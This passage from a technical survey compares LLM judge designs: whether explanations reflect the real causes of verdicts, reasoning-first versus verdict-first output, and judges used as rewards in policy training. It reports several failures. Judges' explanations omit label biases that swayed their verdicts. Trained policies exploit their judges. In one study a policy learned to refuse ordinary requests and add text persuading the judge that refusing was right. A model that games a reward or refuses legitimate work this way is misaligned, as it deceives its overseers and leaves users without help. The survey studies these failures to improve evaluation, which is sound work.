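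*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, adds a causal requirement. A model passes only if its reasoning, explanation and answer all take the same position and its reasoning influences the output that follows. The benchmark tests for this influence by intervening on the reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every kind of explanation to fail some test, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes. They recommend measuring how faithful explanations are on a particular task instead of classifying them as faithful or unfaithful. Most experiments on judges are narrower. They change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether the judge mentions it.

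### Labels that should not matter

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions, with a sentence added to date each answer. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. The answers were the same, so, random variation aside, the dates must have changed the verdict on at least 30 pairs. None of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned a date.

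This design can establish causation because only the dates changed. It also identifies the pairs where the dates decided the verdict. A faithful judge would have mentioned the dates on at least those pairs, so a rate of zero is clearly too low.

A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges with labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity, as well as dates. The shift in this table is the change in how often the judge chose the first answer when the labels swapped places.

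| Judge and task | Label | Shift in choices | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Date | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Education | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B, factual answers | Date | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Date | 32 points | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B, factual answers | Ethnicity | 0 points | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Ethnicity | −3 points | 46% |

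Judges can also mention a factor that seems to have had little effect. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in almost half of its explanations for factual answers, yet swapping the ethnicity labels barely changed its choices overall. Individual verdicts may still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. On average, judges mentioned the labels less often for stories than for factual answers (2% versus 10%), even though the labels affected their choices more for stories.

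These judges are fairly old. The prompt also asked for a JSON object with the choice before the reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. Marioriyad and colleagues didn't test the opposite order, so we don't know whether the judges would have mentioned the labels if they had explained first.

### Writing evidence before the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated* comes closer to testing that. Its five judges, open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two summaries that the same model had written of the same document. The judges saw the pairs with no labels, with one summary labelled as the work of an LLM and the other as the work of traditional software, with those labels swapped, or with uninformative badges. The study calls a judge "cue-invariant" if its verdict $r$ depends only on the texts $X$ and not on the labels $C$:

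$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

It also requires measurable features of the explanation to stay the same when the labels change. This differs from faithfulness. A judge that followed a label and said so would fail because its explanation would change with the label, but one that followed a label and always praised the winner's clarity could pass.

The study compared three prompts. The baseline asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The criteria prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The evidence prompt told the judge to write notes with supporting quotations, score the summaries using only those notes, and then give a verdict. The table shows how often, in 1,000 comparisons, Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary, the second summary or a tie.

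| Prompt | No labels | With labels | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 800 / 200 / 0 |
| Criteria | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 683 / 107 / 210 |
| Evidence | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 | 39 / 38 / 923 |

Showing labels changed Gemma's verdicts greatly with the baseline and criteria prompts, but made almost no difference with the evidence prompt. Labels also had little effect on the other four judges' verdicts with the evidence prompt.

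The presence of labels seems to have affected the verdicts, but it is less clear whether the judges followed any particular label. Gemma still favoured the first summary when the labels were swapped, which a preference for the "LLM" label alone would not explain. The study's summary measures for swapped labels also don't match its raw counts.

In another test, the judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped and were then given the original labels. They changed their verdicts in 75% to 85% of cases with the baseline and criteria prompts, but in 5% to 22% with the evidence prompt.

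Structured reasoning reduced the problem in one form but not reliably in the other. The criteria prompt was the worst of the three when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Under that prompt, verdicts shifted towards the longer summary by 9 to 14 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 points for the baseline and at most 2 for the evidence prompt.

Field order may be one reason. The printed criteria prompt puts the verdict before the explanation and has no field for notes or scores. A judge that followed this template would have given its verdict before writing anything about the criteria. The evidence prompt collected notes first, but it also required quotations and used several turns, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order.

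The evidence prompt also had an advantage on this test because it made judges answer "tie" most of the time. Ties were usually appropriate, since two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But as with SAGE's consistency measures, a judge could get a perfect result by always answering "tie". Adding labels to pairs in which one summary is clearly better would make the test stronger.

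The results on explanations are harder to interpret. When the verdict stayed the same, the study measured how much the explanation changed as $(1-\cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. The reported values of 0.75 to 0.81 would require a similarity of −0.5 or below, which would be rare for two explanations of the same choice, so they may be on another scale. The study also covers only summaries, gives no confidence intervals and did not have people check its scoring of explanations.

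### Does reasoning first make a judge auditable?

Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it, but isn't guaranteed to. A common argument for putting reasoning first is that an auditor can then read what led to the verdict, which holds only if the reasoning did influence it.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested both orders on 500 real-world claims from a fact-checking dataset. The models received each claim with evidence and had to decide whether the claim was true or false.

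| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 89.5% | 88.0% |

The order of the verdict and justification made little difference to accuracy. The largest gap, 2.8 points, amounts to 14 claims in a single run, so it could easily be chance. Qwen3-8B had already reasoned in thinking mode before writing either field. The justifications might still have influenced the verdicts, if they corrected some and made about as many others wrong.

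Researchers can observe the timing more directly in LLaDA, a diffusion model that starts with blank positions and can fill them in any order, because they can see when it fixes each word. Even when the prompt put the justification first, LLaDA fixed its verdict within the first few steps, well before it finished the justification. An auditor reading the output from left to right would wrongly infer that the reasoning came before the decision.

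Ordinary language models can't write the verdict early in this way, but their internal state may determine it early, as Na argues from a probe of a guard model.

Devasier then prevented LLaDA from fixing its verdict until it had written part of the justification. Accuracy was 86.6% when LLaDA had to write a quarter of the text first, though that quarter was mostly JSON punctuation. Accuracy fell to 79.2% when the delay was half the text and 71.9% when it was 90%. LLaDA often had the right verdict early but changed it as errors accumulated in the justification. The auditability argument depends on the text influencing the verdict, and the delay increased that influence but made the verdicts less accurate. Devasier ran the model in an unusual way, with room for only about 48 tokens of justification, so the loss of accuracy may not carry over to longer reasoning.

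Devasier tested the justification's influence on the verdict directly by supplying the justification and letting LLaDA fill in only the verdict. Accuracy was 97.1% with justifications written by people and 57.3% with ones that LLaDA had written to fit a wrong verdict. Devasier hid words such as "true" and "unsupported" in the justifications LLaDA had written so that it couldn't copy the answer.

This shows that the text can change the verdict when LLaDA is given the text first, but not that it normally does, because LLaDA usually fixes its verdict before most of the text exists. The same test would be more informative for a reasoning-first judge, which always writes its text before its verdict. Even then, the edited text might be unlike anything the judge would have written.

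Reasoning can also point to one answer while the model gives another. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a method for computing bounds on how likely a model's output is to satisfy a rule, tested two reasoning models on ten prompts per task. In a coding task, many of the reasoning chains contained a secure draft, but *BEAVER* certified the final answer as risky after 22% of those chains from one model and 49% from the other. On a toxicity task, it certified the answer as risky after only 5.8% and 3.0% of the chains in which the model had decided to refuse. A judge's verdict has less room to depart from its reasoning than a whole program does, but an auditor should still compare a judge's reasoning, or a reward model's critique, with the verdict.

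### Checking an explanation against the case

Supporters of verdict-first output can reply that an auditor can check an explanation against the case whether the judge wrote it before or after the verdict. If a judge writes that 4 does not divide 1900, an auditor can catch the mistake by doing the division.

In another experiment that supports this reply, Devasier forced LLaDA to give the wrong verdict and let it write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the right one. Another 37% contained a logical error and 13% an invented fact. A careful checker with the evidence could therefore have caught most of the wrong verdicts, even though the justifications did not influence them. Checkers would probably catch fewer in practice, because a judge that chose the wrong verdict itself would be less likely to argue against it.

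Checking rationales can also reveal verdicts that are right by luck. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, gave seven judges pairs of answers with an error planted in one answer. The judges wrote a rationale and then a verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the rationales for 100 correct verdicts from each judge and found that 622 of the 700 identified the planted error. A person reviewed all 78 rejections and accepted ten of them, which would raise the share from 89% to 90%. The reviewer could see Claude's decisions, so the review was not fully independent.

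About one correct verdict in ten therefore came without the real reason. On a harder set, the share of correct verdicts with the right reason ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the samples were so small that Gemini's 95% interval ran from 11% to 78%. A weak judge can also score well on this measure because it covers only correct verdicts. GPT-4o-mini scored 75%, but Li and colleagues estimate that it gave both the right verdict and the right reason on only 20% of all the hard items.

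An explanation that identifies a subtle planted error is good evidence that the judge noticed the error, but it doesn't prove that the error determined the verdict. The judge might have picked the same answer because of its position. An auditor can rule that out for a particular pair by swapping the order of the answers.

### Asking a model to audit the explanation

When there are thousands of verdicts, another model will often audit them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied how well models check explanations of decisions made by fixed rules, such as those for public housing. A program can compute exactly which facts led to each of these decisions, although the explanations are not of a judge's own verdict.

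In one case, a family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a denial. The explanation was true but mentioned only the assets, so if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be turned down again.

Three LLM judges each assessed 2,800 explanations of denials that had several possible reasons. Asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5. These ratings were little better than chance at identifying explanations that gave the applicant a way to succeed. The probability that such an explanation was rated higher than one that didn't (the AUROC) was 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The ratings were no better at identifying explanations that cited a rule the system had applied.

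Asking whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would reverse the decision raised the AUROC to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. An auditing model asked only whether an explanation is correct may therefore mark nearly every explanation as correct. Asking whether the decision would change is more useful, at least with a strong model.

An auditor can directly test an LLM judge's explanation of its own verdict. If the judge says it rejected an answer because of a wrong date, the auditor can correct the date and submit the answer again. If the judge now accepts the answer, the date probably mattered, provided that the edit changed nothing else and the judge gives stable verdicts.

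An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar V examined, when there were several reasons to deny a request, fixing one left it denied at least 96% of the time. Similarly, a judge may truthfully cite one of two serious errors in an answer, then still reject the answer for the other after the auditor fixes the first. Correcting all the cited errors at once makes the test fairer, but the judge may not have cited every error.

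An auditor can run these tests whether the explanation came before or after the verdict, and can swap labels or answers even when the judge gives only a verdict. An explanation helps mainly by suggesting what to change. GPT-4o's explanations didn't point to its preference for recent answers, because the dates never appeared in them, so an auditor would have had to suspect the dates independently.

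## Training runs that use verdicts as rewards

When a judge supplies the rewards, its verdicts change the answers it grades next, so training can amplify an error that barely affects the judge's benchmark score. Several teams have trained policies using judges with and without reasoning, and their results conflict.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Several of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight, and the judge's verdict on each becomes a reward $r_i$. The software then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

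$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used this method on medical and scientific questions. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues behind *Reasoning Is Not Free*.) Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights $w_k$, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion ($z_k = 1$) or not ($z_k = 0$). The reward is

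$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}.$$

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so an answer that meets them loses reward.

Suppose a rubric's only criterion is that the answer explains when to see a doctor. The table shows three ways a judge might assess eight answers.

| Verdicts on the eight answers | Advantages |
|---|---|
| True, eight times | 0, eight times |
| 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | −1.81, −0.77, −0.77, 0.26, 0.26, 0.26, 1.29, 1.29 |
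| 8, seven times, and 7 once | 0.38, seven times, and −2.65 once |

In the first row, the policy learns nothing from the group, even if some of the explanations were much better than others. Ratings from 0 to 10 let it learn from those differences, but they can also make it learn from noise. In the last row, a single 7 among 8s counts as heavily against an answer as a single 0 would, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. This happens even if the judge gave the 7 by chance.

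A group of answers provides no training signal only if all its rewards are the same. In a group of eight where six answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, but all eight answers still have nonzero advantages.

Software can also break ties by using the mean of the judge's score distribution instead of the printed score, which helped judges on RewardBench. *RRC* (2026) instead builds rewards from rankings, and argues that judges that write text are better suited to ranking answers than to scoring them. Alternatively, a judge can compare the answers in pairs, so that each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, but eight answers require 28 comparisons.

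### Why training finds errors that tests miss

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation can concentrate on answers that a reward model scores far too high, even when the reward model is accurate on average. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to keep apologising, and the run collapsed.

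The policy also has far more chances to find a trick that fools the judge than a static test has to reveal one. In the largest experiment below, the static test of the judges had 738 examples, while a judge scored at least 1.2 million answers in a full training run. If such a trick appeared in one answer in 10,000, the static test would have about a 7% chance of including it even once, while the policy would produce it about 120 times during training. In practice the policy would produce it far more often, because each success makes it more likely to use the trick again.

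Researchers often measure the damage from training on a judge's verdicts with a design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A stronger "gold" judge stands in for human preferences. It labels the data used to train smaller judges, then scores the policies trained on those judges' rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual pattern, in which the reward keeps rising while the gold score levels off or falls. The design cannot detect answers that also fool the gold judge.

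### Reasoning judges against verdict-only judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this design to compare reasoning judges with verdict-only ones. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning effort. It scored answers to a wide range of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then used about 164,000 of these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

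The verdict-only judges learned to output the score and nothing else. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its score. They then had a round of reinforcement learning, in which a judge that gave the score $\hat{s}$ when the gold score was $s$ earned

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}.$$

A score two points off still received a reward of 0.95. This second stage helped mostly by reducing malformed replies from 5–10% to under 1%.

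Each judge then supplied rewards for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, with the mean of its score distribution as the reward. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and the gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 new prompts throughout training.

The static test did little to predict how the training runs would turn out. Before fine-tuning, most of the Qwen3 models agreed more closely with the gold judge when they reasoned, but fine-tuning nearly closed the gap. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the verdict-only 14B judge scored 87.8 and the reasoning 4B judge scored 85.9, so a developer going by these scores would have picked the verdict-only judge.

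Every policy trained on a verdict-only judge ended up exploiting it. Most eventually earned the full 9 points from their own judge, while their gold scores rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but no size prevented it. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried.

Policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also earned nearly full marks from their own judges, but their gold scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. Gold scores for policies trained on the 1.7B reasoning judge still declined, though less than with the verdict-only judge of the same size.

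### What the successful policies had learned

Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge and found that the sudden improvement came from refusing ordinary requests and adding text meant to convince the judge that refusing was correct. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even though they would have been useless to the person asking.

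The judge already had instructions to watch for answers written to win a high score and to rate them as very poor. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that uses a different judge and different prompts, and compares answers instead of scoring them. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained on an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, learned a similar strategy. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Both policies started from an 8-billion-parameter model that is far less capable than o3.

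GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are no longer among the strongest judges, and newer ones might not be fooled. The Qwen policies also did worse on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy, so the deception doesn't always carry over to a new judge.

Policies exploited both kinds of judge, but the gold judge's scores revealed this only for the verdict-only judges. Policies trained on those judges exploited errors that the gold judge didn't share, so its scores exposed the problem. The reasoning judges had copied the gold judge well enough to share its errors, so policies that exploited those errors scored very well with both. A developer who relied on gold scores would have rejected the first set of policies and released the second. Some of the slow early improvement may have been genuine, but the published examples come from late in training and can't show whether it was.

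### Was it the reasoning?

The judges differed in their training data as well as in whether they reasoned. The reasoning judges trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, while the verdict-only judges trained only on its scores. To test how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues trained two more reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, so these judges had to develop their own reasoning. They also gave a verdict-only judge rubrics the gold judge had written for each prompt.

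| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict-only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, verdict-only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, own reasoning | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, own reasoning | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | High, through deception |
| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | High, through deception |

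The two 4B reasoning judges are the most informative pair. Both reasoned before scoring, and their agreement with the gold judge differed by less than a point, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning led to high gold scores. Reasoning before the verdict was therefore not enough to protect a judge from exploitation.

The experiment doesn't show that imitation would have been enough without reasoning, because a verdict-only judge has no reasoning to imitate. The rubrics were meant to give it similar information, and they raised its agreement with the gold judge above that of the 8B reasoning judge but did not prevent exploitation. However, the gold judge wrote each rubric from the prompt alone, so the rubrics could not convey how it evaluates unusual answers in the way that its reasoning about thousands of actual answers could.

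The amount of reasoning also mattered. The team trained 8B judges on the gold judge's reasoning at three levels of effort. Low effort averaged 43 tokens and reached an agreement of 79.9, medium effort averaged 200 tokens and reached 86.0, and high effort averaged 982 tokens and reached 89.3. Policies exploited the low-effort judge most severely. The medium-effort judge produced better gold scores, especially for Qwen2.5, but the high-effort judge did best on average. Agreement rose with effort, so part of the benefit may come from copying the gold judge more closely.

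When Qwen3-4B served as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, the policies' gold scores barely improved, although the rewards it gave them soon rose.

### The opposite result with a verdict-only gold judge

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a similar comparison on short stories and got nearly the opposite result. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict, without reasoning first, which of two stories Reddit users voted for. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used the gold judge's verdicts to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained verdict-only judges to copy the verdicts directly, and trained thinking judges with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for reaching the same verdict.

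For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. If the judge's two verdicts cancelled out, the software discarded the pair. Otherwise, training made the policy more likely to write the preferred story and less likely to write the other. This method is called online direct preference optimisation.

The thinking judges agreed more closely with the gold judge at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, training with the verdict-only judge produced the policy that the gold judge rated higher at its peak. The average gap was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% in direct comparisons. Five of the eight gaps were clearly above zero, although the intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

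Policies trained on thinking judges also fell further from their peaks, by 130 points on average compared with 60. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B thinking judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. More accurate judges did not always train stronger policies. One thinking judge that matched 79.2% of gold verdicts trained a stronger policy than a later version from the same training run that matched 82.3%.

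Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning, and that the gold judge shared its format with the verdict-only judges and might share their preferences. When another model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two sets of policies, it chose the story from the policy trained on a verdict-only judge 42 times, or about half. High gold ratings also did not guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only run opened with the same line.

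The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The thinking judges in the Raychev study had no gold reasoning to imitate and had to develop their own, like the reasoning judges that policies exploited in the Liu study. In both studies, the judges that did best were those whose training most closely matched how the gold judge worked. The experiments may therefore measure how well a judge imitates the gold judge more than they measure the value of reasoning. Nobody has yet tested this by scoring the same policies with a reasoning gold judge, a verdict-only gold judge and people.

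### Verdict first or reasoning first

Zhang and colleagues tested the order of the fields directly. Their judges returned a JSON object with the explanation before the verdict, the explanation after it, or an empty explanation. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, and the policies were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each pairing of judge and policy was tested on two medical and two science benchmarks, for 16 settings in total, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results.

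Verdict-first judges trained the best policy in 12 of the 16 settings, counting two ties. The averages over the four tests, on a scale of 0 to 100, are much closer, so the count alone makes the evidence against reasoning first look stronger than it is.

| Policy | Judge | Reasoning-first | Verdict-only | Verdict-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 27.0 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 41.2 | 41.2 | 42.1 |
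| Qwen2.5-1.5B | gpt-oss-20b | 28.9 | 28.5 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | gpt-oss-20b | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |

With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, verdict-first beat reasoning-first by an average of 1.8 points. With gpt-oss-20b, the average difference was less than 0.1 points. The study repeated its runs, so we can compare these gaps with chance variation. The gap exceeded the sum of the two standard deviations in only six of the 16 settings. Five of those favoured verdict-first, all with the Qwen judge, and one favoured reasoning-first, with gpt-oss-20b.

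The small judge probably does better with the verdict first for the reason Zhang and colleagues suggest. A model with 3 billion parameters may write a mistaken critique and then follow it, but a critique written after the verdict can't change it. Putting the verdict first also made the judges more lenient, so they recognised more of the criteria that answers met but missed more of the criteria that answers failed.

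The gpt-oss-20b results may not compare the two orders, because the model has a thinking mode. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, the model's reasoning effort can be low, medium or high, with medium as the default. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that all 1,000 replies still contained reasoning after an attempt to switch it off. Zhang and colleagues report disabling thinking mode in a separate set of experiments without training, but they give no such setting for the judges that supplied rewards. The "verdict-first" gpt-oss-20b therefore probably reasoned before it wrote the verdict, which would explain why the order of the visible fields made no difference.

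We can't be sure of that for every reply. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that the larger gpt-oss-120b, at low effort, wrote no reasoning in at least half of its replies. The Qwen2.5-3B judge has no thinking mode, so its results do compare the two orders, but only for a small and fairly old model.

The advantage also shrank with a larger model. When Qwen2.5-7B served as both policy and judge, verdict-first beat reasoning-first by less than a point on each of three tests and lost by 3.5 points on the fourth. On average across the four, reasoning-first was half a point ahead. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, with no measure of variation.

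### Do finer verdicts train better policies?

The same study compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and policies trained on them did better in 10 of the 16 settings. The average gain was 0.7 points. Most of it came from the judge gpt-oss-20b, with which ratings did better in seven of eight settings and the average gain was 1.1 points. Only five of the 16 differences were larger than the sum of the two standard deviations; four favored ratings and one favored true-or-false verdicts. The true-or-false prompt also asked for the explanation first, while the rating prompt listed the score first. But order made almost no difference with gpt-oss-20b, so it probably doesn't explain that judge's gains.

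Ratings made gpt-oss-20b's judgments less accurate but still helped the policies trained on them. This makes sense under GRPO, where distinguishing between the eight answers to a question matters more than getting each verdict right. A judge that scores every answer two points too low produces the same advantages as a perfect judge.

Ties don't fully explain how well the policies trained, though. In one run, a verdict-only gpt-oss-20b gave all eight answers the same reward in 38.8% of groups, compared with 6.2% when it explained first. Tied groups gave the policy no training signal, yet it scored as well on the two medical tests as the policy trained with explanations (26.2 and 32.3, against 26.1 and 32.1). The tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of a single run, so the policy may have caught up later. Verdict-first judging by Qwen2.5-3B also produced more ties than reasoning-first judging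 in every combination, but still trained better policies.

Asking for many verdicts in one JSON object was usually worse than asking for one at a time. When the judge assessed the whole rubric in a single reply, the policies improved in only six of 16 settings and lost 0.8 points on average. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge on science questions, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. Qwen2.5-3B also marked more criteria as met, particularly in the first two thirds of the list. gpt-oss-20b changed much less.

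### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reasoning judge may still train a bad policy if its reasons are poor. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B with two reasoning judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. Both policies' rewards rose steadily, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

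To look for the cause, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark item and check whether the judge's rationale contained the same decisive reason. On HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a rationale that missed the decisive reason, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. In an example from the paper, a judge correctly prefers a kind reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. The benchmark would count that verdict as a success, but a policy trained on that judge would learn to write bullet points.

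Training a judge only on whether its verdicts are right can make it more likely to reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When the judge was rewarded only if both the verdict and the reason were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar effect: a combined reward improved the consistency of a judge's rationales from 25% to 37%. These results fit the Liu study, in which judges that used their own reasoning and were trained only on outcomes were exploited.

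Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used in training, the policies' results correlated strongly with how often the judge gave both the right verdict and the right reason (0.92 to 0.96 on the three benchmarks), but only weakly with the judge's accuracy alone (0.22 to 0.38). The comparison seems to include only seven judges, so the one collapsed run could account for much of the difference. A rationale can also match a reference explanation without being faithful.

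The policy's gains call for the same caution. The policy trained with the improved 14B judge averaged 61.7 over eight tests, up from 53.9 before training, while one trained with a judge that had learned from verdicts alone averaged 59.4. But all of the improvement from 53.9 came from the three tests that language models grade. On the five that programs can score, which cover mathematics, science questions, coding and precise instructions, the policy did slightly worse than before training. It may well have become better at conversation, but given the Liu study, higher scores from an LLM judge are not enough to show that.

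### Choosing a reward model

Reward models that write no reasoning can work. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used one that outputs only a number, and their best Llama-3.1-8B policy rose from 32.1 to 58.7 on AlpacaEval 2. Reasoning helped in the policy, which thought before answering and scored 3 to 7 points higher on chat tests than policies that didn't. The smaller training set, about 7,500 prompts compared with 117,000 in the Liu study, may have given the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model. Language models graded these chat tests too, and on IFBench, where programs check whether the policy followed instructions, its score fell from 23.8 to 22.1.

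When a small judge checks one simple criterion at a time, there is little reason to have it write out its reasoning before each verdict. Ratings probably work better than true-or-false verdicts, particularly with a capable judge. For open-ended answers, where the policy has more ways to exploit the judge, a reasoning judge looks worthwhile only if it has learned from good reasoning and not just from correct verdicts. Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many processors to run theirs as to train the policies, and judging in pairs made training take about six times as long.

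Static accuracy can be used to rule out a bad judge, but not to choose between two that score within a few points of each other. A short training run with each candidate is a better test, as long as something other than the judge's teacher assesses the policies. Tests scored by programs and judges from another model family are useful for this. Somebody should also read the answers, since that is how Liu and colleagues discovered that their best policies were refusing to do the work. The best policy may come from the middle of a run, so it makes sense to save checkpoints and compare them.

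A developer can also use the judge without training the policy on its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues had an unchanged policy write several answers and used a judge to pick the best by scoring each from 0 to 100, with no written explanation. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 points with forty. The policy doesn't learn to exploit the judge's errors, but having more answers gives the judge more chances to pick one that it overrates.

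## Output designs that keep deliberation and a fixed form

Software needs only the verdict in a fixed form, so a judge can reason freely before giving it. Developers can arrange this in several ways, and each can lose or distort the verdict at a different point. Researchers have tested these designs mainly on mathematics and classification. The effects may differ in size for judges, but the designs will probably fail in the same ways.

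### A reasoning field before the verdict

The simplest design puts an explanation field before the verdict in the schema and takes only one call. None of the four models Fan tested lost more than a point with a single reasoning field before the answer. But when Reddy and colleagues enforced a schema with a list of steps before the answer, their models did much worse on MATH-500 than when they answered freely.

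| Model | Free answer | Steps-first schema | Free draft, then the same schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

The paper attributes the loss to the mask because describing the schema in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it lowered them by a further 9 to 28. But that comparison accepted unmasked answers in any form. When the scoring also required valid JSON, five of the six models scored at least as well with the mask as with a prompt-only request. The 14B model scored 47.6% with the mask and 47.0% without it. So the unmasked replies probably contained many correct answers that a strict parser would have rejected.

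A model may also reason less in a list of short steps than in one open field. This might explain why Fan's models did better, though they were also more capable.

If a developer asks for the rationale first but doesn't enforce that order, the output can be harder to parse. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), models that answer questions about images gave noisier output when they wrote the rationale before the answer. Fine-tuning removed most of the parsing errors, but some rationales still didn't fit the answer.

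Developers can easily copy the wrong field order from documentation. An example in Google Cloud's *Instruct the model to explain its reasoning* puts an "answer" field before a "think" field with four numbered thoughts, so a judge with that schema would give its verdict before its reasoning. The example in OpenAI's guide puts the steps before the final answer.

Some current models may also refuse to fill in a field that asks for their thinking or step-by-step reasoning, according to Anthropic, which advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead. On these models, the deliberation has to happen in thinking mode.

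### Thinking mode, then a constrained answer

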